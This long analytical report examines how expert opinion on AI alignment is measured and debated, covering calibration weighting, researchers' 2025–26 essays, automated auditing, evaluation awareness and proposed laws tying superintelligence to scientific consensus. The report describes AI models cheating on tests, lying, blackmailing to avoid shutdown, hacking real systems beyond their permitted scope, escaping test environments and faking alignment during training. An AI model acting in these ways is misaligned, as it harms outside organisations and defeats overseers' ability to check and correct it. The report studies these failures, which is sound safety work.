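| Ben | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3.56 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 36% |
| Carl | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |

Carl's opinion on the real question gets no weight, although his answers are the most precise and he would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting. Six of the ten true values fell outside his ranges, which should have contained nine. Equal weighting would give his opinion a third of the total. Ben is less well calibrated than Ana but more precise, and he keeps a substantial share of the weight.

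Critics worried that the method would look good only on the questions used to set the weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke checked this with 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They repeatedly set the weights with 80 percent of the test questions and scored the combined judgement on the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. The advantage came from precision, since the weighted judgements were roughly twice as informative as the equally weighted ones on the held-back questions, though somewhat less well calibrated.

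Applying this to alignment would require test questions, and some are available. People already make forecasts about AI that can be checked within a year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares one set with what happened. Questions about safety research would be more relevant. Before researchers publish an experiment, experts could predict how often a model will cheat on a new set of tasks, or how much a training method will reduce deception. They could also have predicted how many of the 12 language-model defences re-tested in 2025 would survive, and an expert who trusted the original papers would have scored badly.

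Such questions would identify people who are overconfident about current systems, but Cooke's method assumes that people who judge well on the test questions will also judge well on the real one. For a volcano, both concern similar physical processes. For alignment, the main dispute is about systems more capable than the people overseeing them, and no test question can come from those systems before they exist. In the tournament, near-term accuracy also gave no guidance about long-term risk. A bad score would therefore be a reason to discount someone's confidence in an alignment method, but a good score would be only weak support for it.

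### No survey question about a specific method

None of these surveys includes a question about whether a specific method would align a superintelligent system. Grace and colleagues asked how hard alignment was compared with other problems. Field asked whether people could always switch a badly behaved AI off. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not ask which precautions would work. Attendees at the 2026 summit disagreed in written memos about how well alignment was going, but the survey questions covered only risk, timing and priorities.

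It is tempting to work backwards from the risk estimates, as if a 5 percent chance of catastrophe meant 95 percent confidence in alignment. But an estimate of catastrophe from misaligned superintelligence combines at least three judgments:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(alignment fails, if built) × P(catastrophe, if alignment fails)

Two researchers can give the same probability of catastrophe from superintelligence and still disagree about how likely alignment is to fail. One might be sure that someone will build superintelligence and give alignment a 5 percent chance of failing. Another might think superintelligence has only a 10 percent chance of being built, but that alignment would then fail half the time. If both are certain that a failure would be catastrophic, both would put the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent.

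A usable survey question would have to specify the method and how capable the system is, and define success, for example as avoiding a loss of control in Carlsmith's sense. It would also need a "don't know" option, which many researchers might choose. Their number would matter, because a 70 percent majority among those who felt able to answer means much less if most of the field did not.

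## Alignment in 2025 and 2026: claims of progress and the evidence for them

None of the surveys covers a specific alignment method, so the writing of individual researchers is the best guide to what specialists think of current methods. Several became more hopeful around the start of 2026. Others argued that nobody had yet tested the hardest parts of the problem. Later that year, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. Unlike in the Shuttle and polio vaccine switch cases, the outcome was still unknown in early December 2026.

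### Optimism at the start of 2026

Adrià Garriga-Alonso had worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His essay *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* gives his main premises:

- A model first learns by predicting human writing, which teaches it what people consider good and bad. Later training easily steers it towards the good.
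- Developers then apply more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. In the classic theory this pressure should make models cheat and acquire goals of their own, but in practice they have become better at following their developers' intentions.
- Dishonesty in experiments mostly occurs where the instructions hint at it. In one experiment, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from colleagues. Instructions that strongly encouraged or discouraged such behaviour moved the rate to nearly 100 or nearly 0 percent.
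- Models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning is mostly honest. Nobody had seen a model use it to plan a takeover.
- Developers can use each aligned model to help supervise the next.

Transformer quotes another premise, that developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. Garriga-Alonso thinks progress is too smooth, and training too expensive, for one new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

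Garriga-Alonso was only "fairly convinced", and he considered the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replied that they were also too weak to hide such plans, and that none had appeared. This is reasonable evidence that the models of 2025 had no hidden motive to gain power, but much weaker evidence about motives that might arise only with greater ability or a different kind of training. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Garriga-Alonso's former employer, was less reassured by that year's models. In a November talk, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025), he described deception and cheating serious enough to make developers withdraw versions they had released.

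In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. In the new estimate, he assumes no further progress on alignment. Transformer reports that he found current models more aligned than he had expected and was hopeful about using AI for scalable oversight.

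The size of this change can be expressed in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Going from 45 to 6.5 percent takes the odds of extinction from about 0.82 to 0.07. To justify that change, the new evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 12, meaning that it is 12 times as likely if humanity survives as if AI causes extinction. The Shuttle's 24 safe flights were only 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate of the risk as on the engineers'. Good behaviour by today's models can provide a factor of 12 only if they would probably already show signs of danger in a future where AI causes extinction. Dalrymple may also have changed his mind about some of the arguments, in which case the observations would have to explain less of the change.

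Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reached a more guarded conclusion in his essay *Alignment is not solved*, writing that the problem remains unsolved but increasingly looks solvable. Earlier in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo, because models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests, lying and, in staged scenarios, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. He says the memo aged badly because simple changes to training proved very effective.

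Leike also argues that developers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and this model could then align a superintelligence for them. It would work at a human level, so people could read and check what it did. If humans could have solved the problem eventually, the model could too. Leike thought such a model was close, because by the end of 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code.

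### Automated auditing

Leike's main evidence of progress comes from automated auditing, which he calls the best available measure of alignment, although a very imperfect one. It has three steps:

1. A researcher gives an auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or an AI that faces imminent shutdown unless it harms people.
2. The auditor interacts with the model under test and tries to make it misbehave.
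3. A separate model reads the record of the session and judges how badly the tested model behaved.

On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well. Leike also reports that agentic misalignment, meaning conduct like the staged blackmail, fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. His team achieved this by adding some example data, practice scenarios and material for the model that assigns rewards.

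The score measures how easily one model can provoke conduct that another model flags as bad, in situations that researchers thought to include. A good score means that the audit found little bad conduct, so its value as evidence depends on whether the audit would have found a serious fault if there was one. Claude does Anthropic's automated auditing and most of its transcript reading, so the auditor may share blind spots with the model it tests.

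Anthropic also uses the score to decide what to fix. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the score as evidence, because a training change that teaches a model to handle audits well will look the same as one that improves its motives. Researchers call this Goodharting, after the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on the problem. Leike points out that fixed tests, anecdotes and users' impressions showed the same improvement. Users' impressions are partly independent of the audits, but they come from ordinary use, not from the rare situations where a failure would matter most.

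### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will be too good. Suppose that it misbehaves at a rate r when it thinks a situation is real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of tests. The measured rate is then

m = r(1 − a)

If r stays at 10 percent while a rises from 20 to 90 percent between two versions, the measured rate falls from 8 percent to 1 percent. The scores would suggest an eightfold improvement, even though the newer version was just as likely to misbehave in real use.

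Leike's team looked for this effect by examining models' internal workings as well as their words. While developing Opus 4.5, they found and removed a set of training data that was causing much of the model's awareness of being tested. If that awareness had been hiding misconduct, reducing it should have made the audit results worse. Instead, the finished model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned. Leike concluded that awareness had only a small effect compared with the real progress, but added that he could not speak for other companies' models.

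This is better evidence than the trend in scores, because the result could have contradicted him. It is not decisive, since other training may have improved the model's behaviour, and the internal methods may detect only some kinds of awareness. The result also covers only one model at one level of ability. A more capable model would probably notice subtler signs of a test, such as a customer whose story is a little too neat.

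### Hubinger: the hard parts remain untested

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah that runs from making the steam engine work, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP. If developers only have to train away misconduct they can easily detect, the problem is at the steam-engine end and Hubinger expects them to succeed. He argues that the evidence so far does not rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

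Hubinger argues that as long as a person can read a record and tell whether the model did something wrong, developers can find a fault, fix it and check again. With a system smarter than its overseers, developers no longer have a reliable way to tell good conduct from bad. He says that nobody has really faced this problem yet, because people can still follow what current models do.

The other part concerns how a model's behaviour carries over to situations nobody has checked. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the probability that each of three causes of misalignment would be catastrophic, and he reviewed all three in the essay.

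| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | Assessment in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Seen, but only in an easy form |
| Long-term tasks in the real world produce a power-seeking agent | 20–25% | Not yet really seen, and still the most worrying |

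A persona here is a character the model has learned to imitate. Hubinger thinks today's misbehaving models mostly resemble the AIs of fiction, which make theatrical threats and state their motives. As models improve, training may favour imitating more accurately how a real superintelligence would act, and a misaligned character of that kind would hide its motives far better.

His greatest concern is about training AI on long-term tasks. Companies would profit from an AI that could run a business for years, and they would train it by rewarding results over long periods. Acquiring resources and influence helps with almost any long-term task, so the training would favour agents that seek them. An agent with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to act aligned during training, because training might otherwise change those goals. If it did, the trainers could no longer learn anything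 about its motives from good results.

Hubinger would expect current models to behave well whether or not he is right about these later dangers, so their good behaviour cannot refute him. That makes his view hard to test, though he did lower an estimate when larger models did not show the problem he had described. To get evidence early, he proposes that researchers deliberately build models with a known fault, called "model organisms", and see whether their methods detect and remove the fault. He wanted to do this next for training on long-term tasks.

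### Agreement about superhuman systems

Leike and Hubinger differ more in emphasis than on the facts. Leike writes that his field is still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. He says the problem of aligning models whose output people can't understand is unsolved. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that simple forms of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that much of it starts to fail once models are far above human level. Unlike the others, Garriga-Alonso thinks present tools will probably be enough.

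By October 2026, people in some fields had already begun to trust results before anyone seemed to understand them. They trusted OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, because a program had checked every step. No such program exists for alignment research, where a reviewer has to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means.

This matters for Leike's plan to automate alignment research. He reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where nobody can easily score the answer, and that automated alignment research is one of these tasks. He argues that many parts of it still have a usable metric to optimize, including the automated auditing score. But the AI systems doing the research would then be trying to improve a score when part of their job is to establish whether that score is reliable.

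Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment under the essay, is that copies or close relatives of one model would tend to make the same mistakes if they did most of the research. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Research involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot and which result deserves a second look, so people could not check them all. Leike's proposal to have models replicate important results many times would catch random errors but not shared ones.

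Hubinger also supports automation, but he lists several reasons to keep working on the hard problems directly. Developers would have to align the automated researcher first, which might require solving some of those problems. People who had never worked on them could not judge how well it was doing. If companies were racing, it might not have time to finish.

*An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, another essay from early 2026, offers a different reason for hope. If progress is gradual, the first AI to transform the economy may still be limited in many ways, so people could get a lot of useful research from it while controlling it. In a comment quoted in *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?*, a reader accepted this but answered that most of the danger comes from the far stronger systems that would follow a few years later. The hope therefore depends on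 how much time separates the first transformative AI from those stronger systems, and Leike himself warns that automated AI research might make that time short.

### Irving: the disputes may not end in time

In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote an essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). He put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and said the next two to ten years would decide the outcome. The estimate, which he did not claim was precise, reflected several basic disputes about AI that he expected to stay open until it was too late to change course. He concluded that AI development should be paused now.

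According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving argued that an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other agents. He considered these very close to abilities that companies deliberately train for.

Irving does not consider alignment hopeless, despite his 50 percent estimate. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, said in an August debate that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions, Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Someone can think a problem is solvable and still expect people to fail at it, particularly if they are in a hurry. Greenblatt has similarly written, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

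Published estimates of the risk differ in what they cover as well as in size.

| Person | Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | January 2026 | 5–8% | Human extinction caused by AI, with no further progress on alignment |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Quoted in early 2026 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
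| Irving | October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI |

Hubinger's figure comes from the Tom's Hardware article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The figure is a lower bound for a single decade, so it does not contradict Irving's estimate.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, was more hopeful about reaching agreement. In *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026), she granted that science is slow and that AI moves faster than researchers can study it. For example, in an early 2025 trial by METR, AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, the design failed because participants were unwilling to risk working without AI. Cotra still thought scientists had a chance of agreeing in time on enough to justify serious technical standards, because each new model gives them more to study.

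She pointed out that people used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and that everyone now knows the answers. But those arguments ended because companies did these things. If arguments about superintelligence end the same way, Irving will have been right about the timing.

### Models acting on real systems

Stronger evidence about behaviour outside staged scenarios came from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four tests of hacking ability in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library that programmers download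 code from.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, wrote that the environment had misled the model by accident and the model had believed it. This explains how the models reached the internet, but Anthropic judged the models more harshly, concluding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* notes that this assessment contradicts the explanation Anthropic gave in July.

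Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems. The company had described both in its reports on earlier models, so it knew about them before they affected outsiders, as NASA knew about O-ring erosion before the Challenger disaster.

In these incidents, models wrongly concluded that a real situation was a test and behaved badly. This complicates the usual concern about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave well because it suspects a test. The formula above would therefore give the wrong answer for hacking exercises, where a model has permission to attack whatever is inside the simulation.

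AISI had deliberately enabled internet access in its tests of Mythos 5, so they involved no such mistake. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent (95 percent interval roughly 11 to 35 percent), and affected real people and organisations. The models in these tests and in the four incidents ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have, so the rate does not apply to ordinary customers. But those safeguards restrict what a model can do, and the tests are still evidence about what it will try.

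Anthropic published this assessment alongside an independent report. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. Other companies' models misbehaved too. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated to leave their test environment and attack the website Hugging Face.

These events count against Garriga-Alonso's premise that developers can generally rely on models to follow their intentions. They also weaken Leike's evidence, though less directly. Agentic misalignment had been near zero in Anthropic's tests since September 2025, yet later Claude models did real harm in situations those tests evidently did not represent. Leike can fairly answer that Anthropic found the incidents, saw no attempt at concealment in the four it assessed in September, and changed its practices, which is the kind of learning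 from failure that he and Garriga-Alonso expect.

But developers can learn only from failures they notice, and Anthropic did not find one of the four incidents until August 2026. It had happened in January, when optimism was spreading, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked the set that contained this incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million, had Claude review those, and found no other case as serious. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because the model probably had no chance to do anything similar in most of those transcripts.

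The incidents are mostly neutral for Hubinger's argument. He had predicted that the dangerous cases would be those in which models left no readable record, and these models did leave one, including tens of thousands of messages that the OpenAI agents exchanged about what they were doing. According to *Media Monitor*, Irving wrote that the latest and most capable models increasingly conceal their thoughts. If he is right, the trend supports both his argument and Hubinger's, because several of the optimists' arguments assume that people will still be able to read what models think.

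### Pressures on researchers' opinions

Garriga-Alonso wrote that people working on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, because this protects their jobs and their sense of importance. He acted against that incentive by giving up his own alignment job. But the incentive cannot explain all the worry about AI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on training models rather than on safety. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, treated his departure as part of growing alarm inside the industry.

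Employment at a lab creates pressure toward both optimism and pessimism about alignment. Leike, who leads a team that works to align models, reports that it is succeeding, while Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for failures, warns of failures to come. Both essays are more credible because they include points that weaken their own case. Leike described a year of work on fuzzy tasks with little result, and Hubinger lowered one of his risk estimates and praised current models. Neither essay proposes a pause, but Irving, who no longer works at a lab, calls for one. Three people are too few to show that employment explains this difference, but a salary from a company that builds frontier models could plausibly influence views on a pause in particular.

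Departures change the apparent balance of opinion even if nobody changes their mind. For example, a group of 100 safety researchers at AI companies might include 20 who think current methods will be enough, 60 who think the problem is open and worth working on, and 20 who think the companies are too reckless to work for. If half of the first 20 leave because they think the job is done and half of the last 20 leave in protest, the middle group's share rises from 60 to 75 percent, because only 80 researchers remain. People who think nobody should build such AI systems are also unlikely to apply for these jobs. A poll of a company's safety staff would therefore miss many of those with the strongest views on either side.

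The researchers who remain also share much of their evidence. Hubinger's essay began as an internal Anthropic document, and he thanks 19 people for discussing it, including Leike, so Hubinger and Leike's agreement that superhuman systems are the hard part is not two separate findings. Much of the detailed evidence on both sides comes from Anthropic's models and tests, and Claude helped audit the models and search for the incidents. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misconduct, both the audits and searches could miss it.

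Outside investigators can reduce this dependence if they have enough access. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement helped before the investigation began, because preparing material for METR led Anthropic to find the transcripts its first search had missed.

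## Scientific consensus as a legal condition for building superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". If governments adopted this proposal, researchers' opinions about alignment would help determine whether superintelligence could legally be developed. The Statement does not specify how to establish that scientists agree.

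### Who signed and who objected

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry also signed. The number of signatories later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Because anyone could sign, the total indicates public support but is weak evidence of what scientists think.

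The signatories also understood the request differently. Russell called the proposal a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them. This is a much higher standard than Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control, and if he is right, any consensus that it was safe would be mistaken.

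When the Statement appeared, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed it as too vague to turn into policy. That is a fair criticism of a draft law, but FLI's stated purpose was to publicise opposition to a rush towards superintelligence, and a more exact text would probably have attracted fewer signatures. President Trump objects to such limits because he sees AI as a race. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

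### What a law would have to specify

Legislators would have to make at least six decisions to turn the consensus condition into law. Both supporters and opponents of building superintelligence could try to exploit these decisions.

| Decision | How supporters of building could exploit it | How opponents could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Which scientists count | Hire or fund many more eligible researchers | Limit the list to people who study catastrophic risks |
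| What share must agree | Count only those who answer yes or no | Treat each "don't know" and each missing reply as a no |
| The exact claim | Ask about today's models, or about ideal conditions | Ask for a guarantee that no scientist could give |
| Who asks | Let a body that the industry funds write the introduction | Let a campaign group write it |
| How often | Ask again and again until one poll passes | Put off the next poll |
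| Whether scientists can withdraw their agreement | Build the system before anyone asks again | Use a minor incident to force a reversal |

The exact claim scientists must agree on may be the hardest of these to settle. The Statement requires agreement that superintelligence *will be* done safely, which is partly a forecast of how developers will behave. A researcher could be convinced that a method works and still doubt that every company would use it. In FLI's press release and opinion poll, the condition is that superintelligence *is* safe and controllable, which is closer to a technical judgement. Under either wording, every scientist might agree that superintelligence would probably be safe and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. The claim therefore needs to specify a maximum acceptable risk. Scientists have no special authority to choose that level, though the Statement's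 separate condition of public buy-in could help settle it.

The choice of which scientists count could determine the result. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If the company researchers voted alongside a few hundred academic alignment specialists, the company researchers would decide the outcome. But excluding them would remove many of the people who know the most capable models best.

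A high bar makes it much easier to block a consensus than to manufacture one. Suppose that 1,000 researchers are eligible, 90 percent must agree, and 850 do. A company would need to add 500 sympathetic researchers to the list to reach 90 percent. If 950 agreed, opponents would need to add only 56 dissenters to bring the share below 90 percent. When the required share is t, each dissenter offsets t/(1 − t) supporters, which is nine at a 90 percent bar and 19 at 95 percent. Fixing the list of eligible people before announcing a vote would make it harder for either side to pack the list.

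Repeated polling can also produce a false pass. If 88 percent of a large field agree, a random sample of 1,000 will show 90 percent or more about 3 percent of the time. Over 20 such polls, the chance of at least one pass is more than 40 percent. If the law required two passes in a row, the chance would fall to about 2 percent, assuming opinion stayed the same and the samples were independent.

Whoever runs a poll can influence the result through the wording and through how they report it. In FLI's US poll, 5 percent supported the current unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone who rejects unregulated development may still want their own country to build superintelligence first, under strict rules.

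The Statement has no provision for restoring the prohibition. Withdrawing agreement would achieve little once a superintelligence was out of control, just as polio officials could not easily bring back a vaccine that manufacturers had stopped making. Legislators could reduce this risk by lifting the limits in stages. For example, developers might get permission to build a somewhat more capable system, after which scientists would vote again. If the next stage required 90 percent agreement, the law could restore the limits whenever agreement fell below 75 percent. The gap would keep small changes of opinion from repeatedly lifting and restoring the prohibition.

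### Polls and assessment panels

In *Development of a Novel Methodology for Ascertaining Scientific Opinion and Extent of Agreement* (2024), Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, and his colleagues test a quick way to poll scientists. A coordinator at each participating institution emails its scientists a link to a single statement, and they rate their agreement on a five-point scale, which takes about ten seconds. In June 2023 the team invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to rate the statement that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of those invited, 6,807 (34 percent) replied, more than twice the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. A large majority of respondents agreed with the statement.

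That answer was never in much doubt, so the trial showed that the method could reach many scientists quickly but not how well it would work on a disputed claim. The method has advantages for a consensus condition, because a network of universities can repeat a poll cheaply and one company would find it hard to fill the network with its supporters. Vickers has also argued that agreement among about 95 percent of the relevant scientists is a reliable sign that a claim is correct, and legislators could adopt that figure. But the network has so far reached scientists in general, and a chemist's opinion of an alignment method would mostly be second-hand. Much of the direct evidence is inside AI companies, and university coordinators have no access to it.

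An assessment panel takes much longer, but its members read the evidence before they report. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988, scientists review the published research and governments approve the summary line by line. In 1990 the panel thought that scientists were unlikely to detect the stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. In 1995 it wrote of a "discernible human influence" on climate, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". That was 31 years after the 1990 report, even though scientists could measure the warming throughout.

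IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately rate the agreement as low, medium or high. A panel on alignment could do the same, whereas a poll like Vickers's would record only the agreement. If researchers came to agree that some method would control a superintelligence, the panel could report high agreement but only limited evidence, because nobody would have tried the method on one. A legislature that required both high agreement and robust evidence would then keep the prohibition.

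AI already has a report of this type, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and about 100 experts write with advice from some 30 countries. The first edition, in January 2025, reported broad consensus that the AI of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but great disagreement about the following years, with some experts calling a loss of control implausible and others likely. The second edition, in February 2026, warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities. The report is useful because it records disagreement, but it does not recommend policies, and certifying that a ban could end would be a very different job. Opponents of a ban would also point out that Bengio signed the Statement.

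The UN General Assembly created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it could describe what researchers think about alignment but could not decide whether to lift a prohibition. The United States, the leading AI power, opposed the appointment of the members, so American developers or lawmakers might not accept the panel's findings.

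### What would end the limits in a treaty and three bills

Other proposals rely on measurements, a regulator or a later political decision. They differ greatly in what would bring their limits to an end.

| Proposal | Main limit | What would end it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
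| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Possible conditions include a record of success in alignment research and a consensus on methods | Governments, led by the United States and China |
| Data center moratorium bill, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centers | A later law that expressly ends the moratorium | Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026: ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | No condition | Congress, by repealing the law |
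| The same bill: pause | Developing advanced AI | A working regulator with rules and review processes | A new federal department |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Models that a regulator judges dangerous | A decision about each model | A regulator in the Commerce Department |

The MIRI treaty's day-to-day operation relies on measurements. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and track the specialised chips that large runs need. Inspectors can check these limits, but the limits weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that previously needed about 240 times as many. Partly for this reason, they would also restrict research.

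Scher and colleagues return to expert opinion, however, when they discuss ending the halt. They suggest that the conditions might include "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a years-long record of solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious international development project under global monitoring. They leave the details open, including how to measure the consensus.

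MIRI's researchers use the word "consensus" loosely when they write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Their evidence includes a 2023 statement signed by hundreds of prominent people and a survey in which 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Because they claim only that the threat is significant, they don't need a majority to give a figure that high. But a developer could not convincingly cite 38 percent as evidence of a broad consensus that superintelligence was safe.

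The data center bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 mentions the Statement's condition but gives it no force. In its findings, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* quotes the call for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus. But the moratorium would last until Congress passed a law to end it, according to the text quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress could pass that law without scientific consensus.

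Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed this with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders' office says the bill would ban superintelligence "permanently" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), and the sponsors' summary gives no condition for lifting the ban (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Their definition covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower threshold than FLI's, which requires a system to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

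The bill's pause on other advanced AI would end on administrative conditions. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations and would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Nobody would have to show progress on alignment first. A government that favoured AI could end the pause early by filling the posts quickly and publishing weak rules, while one that opposed it could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Scientists would sit on an advisory board, but the department would decide. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

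The bill is therefore stricter than the Statement about superintelligence, because no amount of evidence or agreement would end the ban, and less strict about the systems that might lead to it. It does ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which include deceiving humans and automating AI research. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If the sponsors are right, the bill would make some current models illegal. So a rule based on listed traits can be as open to dispute as one based on consensus.

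The bill divided people who worry about AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including an OpenAI safety researcher. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposed a permanent ban by one country, but wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a pause of some years might be necessary until there were "much better ideas about regulation and alignment". His condition resembles the Statement's and is just as hard to measure.

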